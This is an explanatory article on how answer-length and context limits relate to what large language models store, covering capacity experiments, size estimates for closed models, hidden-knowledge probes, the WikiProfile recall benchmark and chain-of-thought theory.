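# How limits on answer length and context restrict what a language model can tell of what it has learned

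## How much a model stores and how much one answer can hold

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large part of the written web, and it learns a great many facts, from capital cities to the opening years of minor bridges. A person who asks it a question sees only a tiny part of what it has learned in the answer. Sometimes the rest would not fit. In other cases, a short answer has room for a fact, but the model leaves it out or gets it wrong, even though it states the fact correctly when asked in another way. Researchers disagree about why. Some think recall fails whatever the length of the answer, some think models need to write more before they answer, and others find that greater length mainly adds errors. The disagreement depends partly on how much a model can store and how much one answer can hold.

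### Tokens, weights and the context window

Models read and write in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use, which in recent models often has 100,000 to 250,000 entries.

Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that the program multiplies its inputs by. These weights hold everything the model retains from its training text. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from information that the user puts in the prompt.

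To write, the model passes the text so far through its layers and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use, plus computation for attention to earlier tokens, which grows as the text gets longer. The amount of computation does not depend on how hard the token is to predict. If the next token is the year in which a museum opened, the model has one pass through its layers to produce it. In the standard design, the model can do more computation before answering only by writing other tokens first. Many current models do this in a reasoning trace, which comes before the final answer and which the user often does not see.

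The context window is the largest number of tokens, prompt and output together, that a model can take into account at once. The output limit is the largest number it may write in one response. The developers publish both:

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Output limit (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1M | 128K |
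| Gemini 3.x Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite (Google) | 1,048,576 (input) | 65,536 |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also gives a prompt limit of 922,000 tokens. That limit plus the 128,000 tokens of output equals the window, so the prompt and answer share it. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, which lists a 200K window and a 32K output limit for the older Claude Opus 4.1. The Gemini figures come from Google's documentation for Firebase developers and predate Gemini 4. AI Toolbox (2026), a third party, lists the same two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, with 65,536 as the default output.

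The output limit depends partly on how the provider sets up the service. Anthropic allows Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 up to 300,000 output tokens per request through its batch service, more than twice their ordinary limit.

### How researchers measure storage

Invented facts make storage easier to measure than real ones, because nobody knows how much information a real training text holds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 10 million imaginary people for their main experiment. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. A program drew the values at random and put them into varied English sentences. The attributes, with the choice of pronoun, can combine in about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ ways. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 47.6, so it takes 47.6 bits to specify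 one person's facts once the name is known. (The place of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer.)

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained small models of the GPT-2 design from scratch on these texts and looked at the loss on exactly the tokens that carry facts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts: it is zero when the model gives the right value a probability of 1. They computed the bits stored per parameter as

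R = [ N × log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N × log₂(S₀ / e^p₂) ] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the 160 million possible names, S₀ the 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations of attributes, p₁ and p₂ the loss on names and on attributes, and P the number of parameters. A person's attributes count for the full 47.6 bits if the model has learned them perfectly (p₂ = 0), and for nothing if it can only guess among all the combinations (e^p₂ = S₀). Each name adds between 4 and 14 bits, depending on N.

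Models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained on each fact 1,000 times, had a peak capacity of 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter. Their depth and width had little effect on this capacity. On this basis, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than their estimate for English Wikipedia and all English textbooks.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies to nearly ideal training. With 100 exposures to each fact, peak capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the finished weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Junk text reduced capacity the most. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, and 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. More exposures reversed most of this loss, as did a marker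 at the start of the useful passages, which reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A real training set is full of rare facts and junk, so a real model presumably stores less than 2 bits per parameter, though how much less is unknown.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher number by training models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore holds 11 bits and a string 704, so N strings hold N × 704 bits, with no patterns to generalise from. The researchers measured memorisation by subtracting from this total the length of the shortest encoding of the strings that the model's predictions allow. As the data set grew, the memorised amount rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, in models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters.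 Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Morris and colleagues describe the lower figure, 2 bits per parameter, as an estimate based on quantization, the compression of weights, but Allen-Zhu and Li derived it from the loss and used quantization only as a later check. The gap between 2 and 3.6 more likely comes from what each team asked of its models. In the biographies, only names and values count as knowledge, yet the weights also have to store English grammar and the stock sentences. There is some direct evidence that wording takes up space. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single fixed biography instead of many rewordings, capacity was slightly lower, which they attributed to models memorising sentence structure. Random strings have no such overhead. They are also a less demanding test, since the model only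 has to continue a string whose beginning it is given, whereas models could, after some further training, answer questions about the biographical facts. The amount of repetition also differed, and in the training that Morris and colleagues describe, a set of 100,000 random strings was repeated about 20,000 times. Neither team ran an experiment to separate these causes. For facts that a user might ask about, 2 bits per parameter is the more relevant figure.

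### The arithmetic of one answer

Take a model with a trillion parameters. At 2 bits each it could store 2 trillion bits.

The model chooses each token of its answer from a vocabulary of V tokens. Each choice carries at most log₂(V) bits, so an answer of L tokens carries at most L × log₂(V) bits. For a vocabulary of 200,000, log₂(V) is about 17.6, so an answer of 128,000 tokens carries at most 2.25 million bits. That is one part in 890,000 of what the model could store, or one part in 1.6 million if it could store 3.6 bits per parameter.

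Real answers carry far less information than this maximum, which an answer reaches only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at every position. Such an answer would look like gibberish. In English, most of each sentence can be predicted from the rest of it. The sample biography that Allen-Zhu and Li print is 54 words long, or about 80 tokens, and one of its sentences reports that the person "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" at a university. That sentence conveys only which of 300 universities it was. Eighty tokens could in principle carry about 1,400 bits, but the biography carries 47.6, not counting the name, or roughly 0.6 bits per token.

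At that density, a full answer of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,600 biographies and 76,000 bits, or one bit in every 26 million of the 2 trillion. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that real prose is also sparse, with fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge in the 20.5 billion words of Wikipedia and the textbooks, or less than 0.7 bits per word. A bare table of names and dates would hold more than prose of the same length, but still only a tiny fraction of the 2 trillion bits.

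So a single answer can hold only a small fraction of what a large model stores. But this bound applies to each answer separately, and different prompts can bring out different parts of the stored information. At the theoretical ceiling, it would take about 890,000 full-length answers to carry 2 trillion bits. At OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, that output would cost about $5.7 million. At the density of the biographies, it would cost nearer $170 million. Researchers have tried to extract facts systematically over many prompts on a smaller scale.

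The limit on how much one answer can hold also does not explain why a model gets a particular fact wrong. A birth date, for example, takes a few tokens and fits into the shortest answer that any service allows, so lack of space is not why a model fails to give it.

### From stored facts to the size of closed models

The number of facts a model has stored can also be used to estimate its size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many parameters their leading models have, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the numbers from how many obscure facts each model gets right. (This is Bojie Li of Pine AI, not the Li of the biography experiments.) The paper argues that better training methods can pack more reasoning ability into the same number of weights, but that reasoning cannot supply a fact such as the year a particular sports club was founded. Even if the year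 is known to lie between 1500 and 2025, identifying it takes about 9 more bits, which a model has to store in its weights.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The model must answer them without search or documents. Li set the tiers mostly by using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to a model's tier if that model answers it and the next smaller one does not. Many of the harder questions ask for founding years from the public database Wikidata. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one real paper, system, institution or co-author. Li scored 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to their scores against the logarithm of their size. Every tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and the line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.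 To estimate a closed model's size, one finds the point on the line that matches its score.

GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which puts its estimated size at about 4.7 trillion parameters. Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5% correctly, for an estimate of about 3.5 trillion. The error bands are wide, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5, and the line was fitted to only two models of known size above 1 trillion. When Li left out each known model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, but the prediction for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, was 18 billion, and the prediction for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron was 490 billion.

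Li presents the method as a consequence of the storage limit, which sets a minimum number of weights for storing a given number of facts. Here that minimum is very low. At 9 bits each, 1,400 answers come to 12,600 bits, which a model with 6,300 parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter. The estimate depends on the fitted line and on the assumption that the closed models learned from broadly similar text, so that the 1,400 questions sample a much larger stock of facts in the same way for all of them. That assumption is plausible for general web text but hard to check for any one developer.

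Two of Li's other results are stronger evidence about storage. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. For these models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better than the number used for each token (it accounts for 67% of the variation, against 41%), as expected if facts are spread across all the experts. In the second result, among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have been 1.29 points a month if it had matched the improvement in general capability per parameter that other researchers report. This gives some reason to apply a capacity figure from small experimental models of 2024 to today's much larger models.

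The scores, though, measure what a model stores only indirectly, through what it writes. The estimated size is 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li does not conclude from this that the model shrank. Opus 4.8 declines to answer far more often, and a refusal earns no points, so its estimate is a lower bound. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers also changes the scores. Across 30 pairs of the same model with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the score in 18 and changed it by 2.3 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, which on Li's line is the difference between one model and another twelve times its size.

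### Four limits on what an answer contains

Li's paper opens with an example that helps distinguish the reasons a stored fact may not appear in an answer. For three years, Li and a few colleagues asked each new model about the USTC Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university whose challenges have odd Chinese titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the titles. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest.

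Nineteen titles take perhaps a few hundred tokens, so they fit in one answer. The output limit would matter only if someone wanted, say, the complete solutions to every challenge from every year.

A model can stop writing long before it reaches its output limit. It might list six titles and stop with more than 100,000 tokens left, because it learned in training what a finished answer looks like. Asking for a longer list might then produce the missing titles, but raising the output limit would not.

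The amount of computation before the answer can also limit what a model tells, even in an answer of three words. A model that has to begin its list at once gets a single pass through its layers for the first token of the first title. With a reasoning trace, it can first write down the year, the organisers and the kinds of puzzle. Each of those tokens adds another pass and becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token.

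Finally, the question may not lead the model to recall the fact. A general question about the contest is unlike the web page where the titles appeared, and a prompt quoting the first lines of that page might produce titles that the question does not. A higher output limit or a longer answer may not help.

All four assume that the fact is in the weights, which a single failed answer cannot establish. Li takes the answers from 2024 to 2026 as evidence that successive models came to store the fact, and this may well be right. But GPT-4o could have invented titles either because it had never stored the real ones or because it had stored them and the question did not retrieve them. The second explanation is plausible, since Allen-Zhu and Li report that in their earlier experiments, models that had seen each biography in only one wording could reproduce the text word for word but answer almost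 no questions about the people in it.

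## The view that models store facts they fail to recall

Allen-Zhu and Li could check what their models had stored because they had written the training text. Outsiders do not know exactly what text a commercial model was trained on. To support a claim that such a model has stored a fact but cannot recall it, they need a way to detect the fact other than asking the question. Researchers have tried rewording the prompt, examining the probabilities behind an answer, examining the activity inside the network, and showing the model the beginning of the passage from which it probably learned the fact. In most of these experiments, a correct answer takes only a few words.

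### Cloze tests and latent knowledge

Early tests were cloze tests, in which a model fills a gap in a sentence. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni and colleagues (2019) gave models factual statements with a word missing and counted a fact as known if the model supplied the right word. A right answer is fair evidence that the model has stored the fact, unless the answer is easy to guess, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because another wording might have worked. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang and colleagues (2020) looked for better wordings and got more right answers. A cloze test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model has stored.

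In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of truth in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute as it reads a text, rather than in its output. Other authors now use "latent knowledge" and similar terms in several ways. Some mean correct answers that a grader rejected because of their wording, which are failures of grading rather than recall. Others mean answers that a model rated as likely but did not give, and still others mean answers that only the activations reveal.

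### Correct answers among the likely tokens

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the tokens that a model rates as likely but the software does not pick. They report that when a model writes a wrong answer, or "unsure", the correct answer is often among the other high-probability candidates. Under their metric, Hits@k, a model gets credit if the correct answer is among the top k candidates, whatever it goes on to write. They tested values of k including 5, 10 and 50, on questions about subjects of varying popularity.

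How strongly a hit suggests that the model has stored a fact depends on k and on the question. If the answer is one of about 200 countries, a model that listed 50 of them at random would include it about a quarter of the time. A hit at k = 5 on the maiden name of a minor politician would be much harder to explain by luck. Even then, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 5% and a wrong one 40% has stored something about the fact but does not know it in the ordinary sense.

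In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), Tao and colleagues also studied what happens when the prompt lets the model decline. They told the model to answer in as few words as possible and to write "unsure" if it didn't know, and they included a worked example in which the right response to a question about an invented country is "unsure" (an appendix to the preprint has the full prompt). Such prompts suppress some correct answers, because the model withholds answers in which it has low confidence, so "unsure" is poor evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact. Some users may still want such a prompt, since it also suppresses many wrong answers.

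### How *Inside-Out* defines hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a formal definition and a more demanding test. They argue that a single answer is a bad measure of what a model knows, because it can change with the wording of the question or the rule for picking tokens. They instead collect many candidate answers to a question and check whether the model scores the correct ones above the incorrect ones. For a given scoring method, the model's knowledge of the answer is

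K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

K is 1 if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. Ties count as failures.

The scoring method can be external or internal. External methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. The simplest is the probability of writing the answer, P(a|q), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A variant corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of those probabilities. A third external method shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of a yes. The internal method is a probe, a linear classifier that estimates whether an answer is correct from the model's activations after it has read the question and the answer. By the paper's definition,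 a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is higher by an internal method than by any external one, with a margin large enough to rule out chance.

The paper works through the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", as put to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. These are the scores for six candidate answers:

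| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
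| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When answers are scored by how likely Gemma is to write them, "Volvo" scores higher than every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. When Gemma judges proposed answers, "Volvo Buses" does far better but ties with "BMW Group", and K rises to 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. Yet Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. It sometimes wrote "Volvo", perhaps because the word is in the question.

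The example also shows that K can be perfect even when every answer gets a low score. The probe gave "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, a narrow margin. Judging each answer separately against a threshold of 0.5 would have ruled out all six. K depends only on the order of the scores, so "perfect knowledge" in this paper means a perfect ranking.

### The experiment and its results

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on about 1,700 questions each. The questions ask who someone's spouse is, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The researchers picked these types because each question has only one answer, and it is hard to guess. Capital cities would be easier to guess because there are only about 200 of them.

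For each question, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and then sampled 1,000 more, instructing it to reply with only the name. For 64% of questions, the answer in the database was not among these, so they added it by hand. Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from another developer, then marked every answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its decisions themselves.

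For all three models and all four types of question, the probe gave a higher average K than the best external method. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70. This does not mean that 40% of the facts the models have stored are hidden.

The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model to judge a proposed answer was always the best of the three external methods. For Llama it came close to the probe, while the other two were much further behind. So Llama could often recognise a correct answer that it was unlikely to write. Most of what the probe found in Llama was also available in plain text if someone had already thought of the right answer and asked about it.

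For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the database answer, yet the probe ranked it above every incorrect candidate when the researchers added it. The figure is 7.2% under a stricter count, which requires that no correct answer appeared in any wording and that the model gave the database answer a probability below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation. The researchers' figures for checking the grader imply more than 200 distinct wrong answers per question about spouses, so a random score would seldom put the true spouse first. If the probe's scores do reflect the model's own knowledge, for roughly one question in fourteen the model has stored enough to pick out the correct name but almost never writes it.

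### What a probe might have learned

The probe is itself a trained model, but the information it uses to tell one candidate answer from another has to come from the language model's activations, not from facts the probe learned in training. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training appeared as an answer in the test, or the reverse. Training on half the data gave almost the same result. A linear classifier of this kind has only a few thousand weights, and it cannot contain the spouses of people who were absent from its training data.

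But the activations could contain something useful other than the fact. They may encode that a name is plausible for a Norwegian novelist of the 1920s, even if the model has not stored who wrote the book, and a probe could learn to use that information. The activations may also indicate whether a topic is familiar to the model, which would help a probe sort answers across many questions even if the activations did not contain the answer to any particular one.

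The design deals with part of this because K compares answers only within one question, so general familiarity with the topic doesn't help. The wrong candidates were the model's own guesses, so most were plausible. The researchers trained the probe on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled more randomly. They wanted the probe to learn to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, rather than questions the model can answer from those it can't. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether other training methods would have caused the problems they feared.

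The probe may have learned to prefer names written in the database's style. Every right answer in the training set matched the database entry, and the answer that the researchers added by hand in the test was also a database entry. Such a preference would have given the probe an advantage on the questions behind the 9% figure.

The probe is also far from reliable. The answer it ranked highest among the 1,000 samples was correct for 23.7% of questions, although the samples included at least one correct answer for 44.3%. The researchers reply that they need only one internal method that beats the external ones, and that a better method would find more hidden knowledge. This reasonably answers the objection that the probe misses a lot, but it doesn't address whether the probe picks up something other than facts.

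In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) describe it as an open question whether internal methods reliably show that a model has stored a fact. They cite half a dozen papers, including *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* by Haller and colleagues (2025), which argues that a model's internal representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. Calderon and colleagues also suggest another reading of *Inside-Out*, in which a fact that seems accessible only through the activations may be one that the model would state in the right context.

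### Testing recall without opening the model

Calderon and colleagues test that idea with a benchmark called WikiProfile. It needs only the text a model writes, so it works on closed models too. Three of the five authors also worked on *Inside-Out*, so the two studies test the same idea in different ways but are not independent.

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which most developers probably include in their training text. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two tests check whether the model has encoded it. The first gives the model the start of the Wikipedia text, up to the words "along with bassist", and asks it to continue. The second uses the same passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about who the bassist was. The passages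 average 116 words and never contain the answer.

Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, one in words close to Wikipedia's and the other in everyday language. The other two are reversed and ask which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again.

The prompts asked for the answer alone, and each model answered every question eight times. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two tests with the passage, and it recalls the fact if it passes all four questions without the passage. Calderon and colleagues ran the recall questions both with and without a reasoning trace, which they call thinking, but always ran the encoding tests without one, so that the model could not work out the answer step by step.

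The study covers 13 models from Google and OpenAI and about 4.5 million answers. The figures below are percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled at once | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
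| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all facts despite having encoded them. Reasoning reduced these shares to 11% and 12%. Most of their remaining errors were therefore failures of recall, whereas the smallest Gemma model had mainly failed to store the facts. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that Gemma 3 had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had encoded but could not recall rose to a peak of 33% with reasoning and 40% without. The larger Gemma 3 models thus stored many more facts but could not recall a good deal of what they had added.

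### Could the passage give the answer away?

A hundred-word passage about a band contains many hints. If a model can guess the bassist from those hints, the test will count the fact as encoded when it isn't, and the model's failure to answer the question alone will look like a failure of recall.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. Their instructions for choosing facts reject "South Africa" as the home country of an airline based in Johannesburg, since a reader could answer that without knowing anything about the airline. Further checks kept only about 36% of the 33,709 candidates. But some of the examples that the instructions recommend are still fairly easy, such as that Panama disease infects banana plants, or that Liam Broady is a British professional tennis player, where the missing words are "tennis player". If items like these survived the later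 checks, a strong model could get some of them right from general knowledge and the surrounding text.

Gemma 3 1B saw the same passages and had the right answer for only 14% of facts, so most of the passages do not give the answer away to a weak reader. But a stronger model is better at guessing, which may explain part of the rise from 14% to 98%. One could measure this effect with passages about events after a model's training ended, since the model could only guess the answers.

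The reasoning results are better evidence. With a reasoning trace, GPT-5 recalled a further 21.5% of all facts without seeing the passage, so it cannot have guessed them from the passage. It also had to answer in both directions, and the facts involve a single step, so there is little to deduce. The objection is stronger for the 11% to 12% of facts that the strongest models never recalled. The only sign that the models stored these facts is that they answered correctly after reading the beginning of the article.

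### How much strict rules add to the gap

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if a model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Calderon and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that one success is enough to show storage, whereas a model that knows a fact should be able to state it however someone asks. This is reasonable as a definition of knowledge, but it makes the headline rate of recall failure higher than a typical user would experience. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 without reasoning passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reversed questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, which means it failed to recall about one encoded fact in three. Someone who asks a direct question about an encoded fact will therefore get a failure only about one time in six.

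Grading is another possible source of error. If the answer key lists "RATP Group" as the owner of a Paris metro station and the model writes the company's full French name, a program that compares strings will mark the correct answer wrong. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, suspected that many apparent gaps in knowledge come from such mismatches. Without changing the model's weights, they let it write only names from a fixed list, each in one agreed form, by allowing at every step only tokens that continue a name on the list.

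They measured the effect on a set of 19,137 general questions using F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with how complete its answers are. The F1 score of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 20.8% to 33.0%, slightly above the larger model's score under ordinary grading. On a set of more specialised questions, the larger model's score rose from 8.7% to 32.0%.

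Only part of this gain comes from correcting for wording. The list for each question contained only names of the right kind, such as broadcasters for a question about a broadcaster, which makes the task more like a very long multiple-choice question. When El Hamdani and colleagues used a single list of 3.6 million names for all questions instead, the larger Llama scored 35.8% and the smaller one 29.1%. Using agreed forms of names therefore accounts for 3.5 of the 13.7 points the larger model gained and 8.3 of the smaller model's 12.2. The rest comes from the narrower choice. A list can also supply part of an answer, because once only one name fits what the model has written so far, the software has to complete that name. The method shows that exact matching undercounts what models know, but the size of the gain does not measure how many facts were hidden.

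The two main studies largely avoid the problem because both used a language model to grade answers by meaning. In *Inside-Out*, exact matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the distinct correct answers, depending on the type of question, but a manual check found that the grading model missed almost none. In WikiProfile, graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers.

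WikiProfile also provides a rough estimate of how much lenient grading would matter. Its main analysis leaves out answers that are right but more or less specific than the key. When Calderon and colleagues gave these answers just enough credit to pass, the share of facts that GPT-5 had encoded but could not recall without reasoning fell from about 34% to 32%. For Gemini 3 Pro, it fell from 26% to 24%. Strict grading therefore accounts for perhaps two points of each share, and the requirement that a model pass all four questions accounts for much more.

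### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used WikiProfile to compare facts from the least-visited fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones at once and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. In 10 of the 13 models, the recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors on rare facts to models lacking the capacity to store them. That explanation still fits the smallest Gemma models, but the strongest models seem to have stored most of the rare facts in this test.

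The facts that WikiProfile counts as rare may not be very rare in training data. Every fact comes from the opening paragraph of an English Wikipedia article, which other websites may well copy, and page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in training. The founding years of sports clubs in Li's test are probably more obscure. A model that encodes 95% of the facts in WikiProfile hasn't necessarily stored 95% of what a user might ask about.

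Reversed questions were also harder for 12 of the 13 models in WikiProfile. Berglund and colleagues (2024) had described this "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" in training often fails when asked what B is. For example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. Wording mattered much less. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's text and questions in everyday language, and none showed a significant difference.

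When Calderon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, the disadvantage disappeared. Nine models did better in the reversed direction, and the other four did about as well in both. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the link between the two names in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

The multiple-choice result does not show that the model has stored the reverse link, from the bassist to his band, because a model with only the forward link could also pass. The question names Bobby Paterson and the options include Love and Money, so the model can check each band by recalling who played bass in it. Either way, the model has stored the fact and a plain question fails to bring it out, which is enough to support the view that recall is the problem. But the two readings suggest different remedies. If the model lacks the reverse link,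 it has to think of candidate bands and check them to answer the open question, and it cannot do that in three words.

### What reasoning recovers

When the models with built-in reasoning could write a reasoning trace first, they recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall immediately. They got at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded right. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning mainly helps a model recall what it has already stored. The gains were largest where recall had been weakest. Reasoning added 20.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

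These gains come from more than extra chances to hit on the right answer. The models with built-in reasoning mostly became more consistent, which would not happen if reasoning only made their answers more varied. More variety would only make a model more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts. The Gemma 3 models are not trained to reason, so Calderon and colleagues told them to reason before answering. The three larger ones then gave at least one correct answer more often but were less often right almost every time. Asking a model to write more may therefore do less for recall than training it to reason, although the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

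The totals also slightly overstate how much models recall with reasoning. They count a fact as recalled if the model succeeds either with or without a reasoning trace, and models recall some facts only without one.

When GPT-5 reasoned in writing first, it recalled almost two thirds of the facts that it had encoded but could not recall in an immediate answer. A model's weights are the same with and without reasoning, so these recovered facts are probably the study's best evidence that models store more than they state immediately. They also count against the strongest version of the view, which holds that recall fails however much a model writes.

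## The view that models recall more when they write more before answering

In WikiProfile, models recalled many more facts when they wrote a reasoning trace first, but the results do not show why. Each token a model writes gives it more computation before it answers, so perhaps any text would help equally. Or perhaps the content matters, because a model can predict the answer from related facts it has written down. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text could test this. The meaningless text should help as much as real reasoning if only computation matters, and not at all if only content matters.

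### Why written tokens add computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, the computation runs from the bottom layer to the top. A layer can use what the layers below it have computed, both for the current token and, through attention, for earlier ones, but it can't use anything from the layers above. If layer 40 computes a person's name, layer 20 can't use that name to retrieve a fact about the person in the same pass.

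Writing the name gets around this because the name enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so every layer can use it. Because each token can build on the last, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows with the length of the text, although the number of layers stays the same.

Meaningless text, which researchers call filler, adds less than meaningful text. If the filler is a row of dots that is the same for every question, the dots carry no result back to the bottom layer. The network still computes something at each dot, and the answer can draw on this through attention, so filler lets the network do more work in parallel. But the number of layers still limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be.

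### What the theory proves

Researchers call the steps a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that writing one lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve otherwise. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) then described more generally how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it may write first.

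Their results apply as the length of the input, n, grows without limit. Earlier proofs had shown that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer that answers at once can't do some tasks, such as tracking the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. Writing about log n tokens first helps little, if at all. With a number of tokens proportional to n, a transformer can track the cups and imitate any machine with a fixed number of states. If the number of tokens can grow as any power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, writing one token per step.

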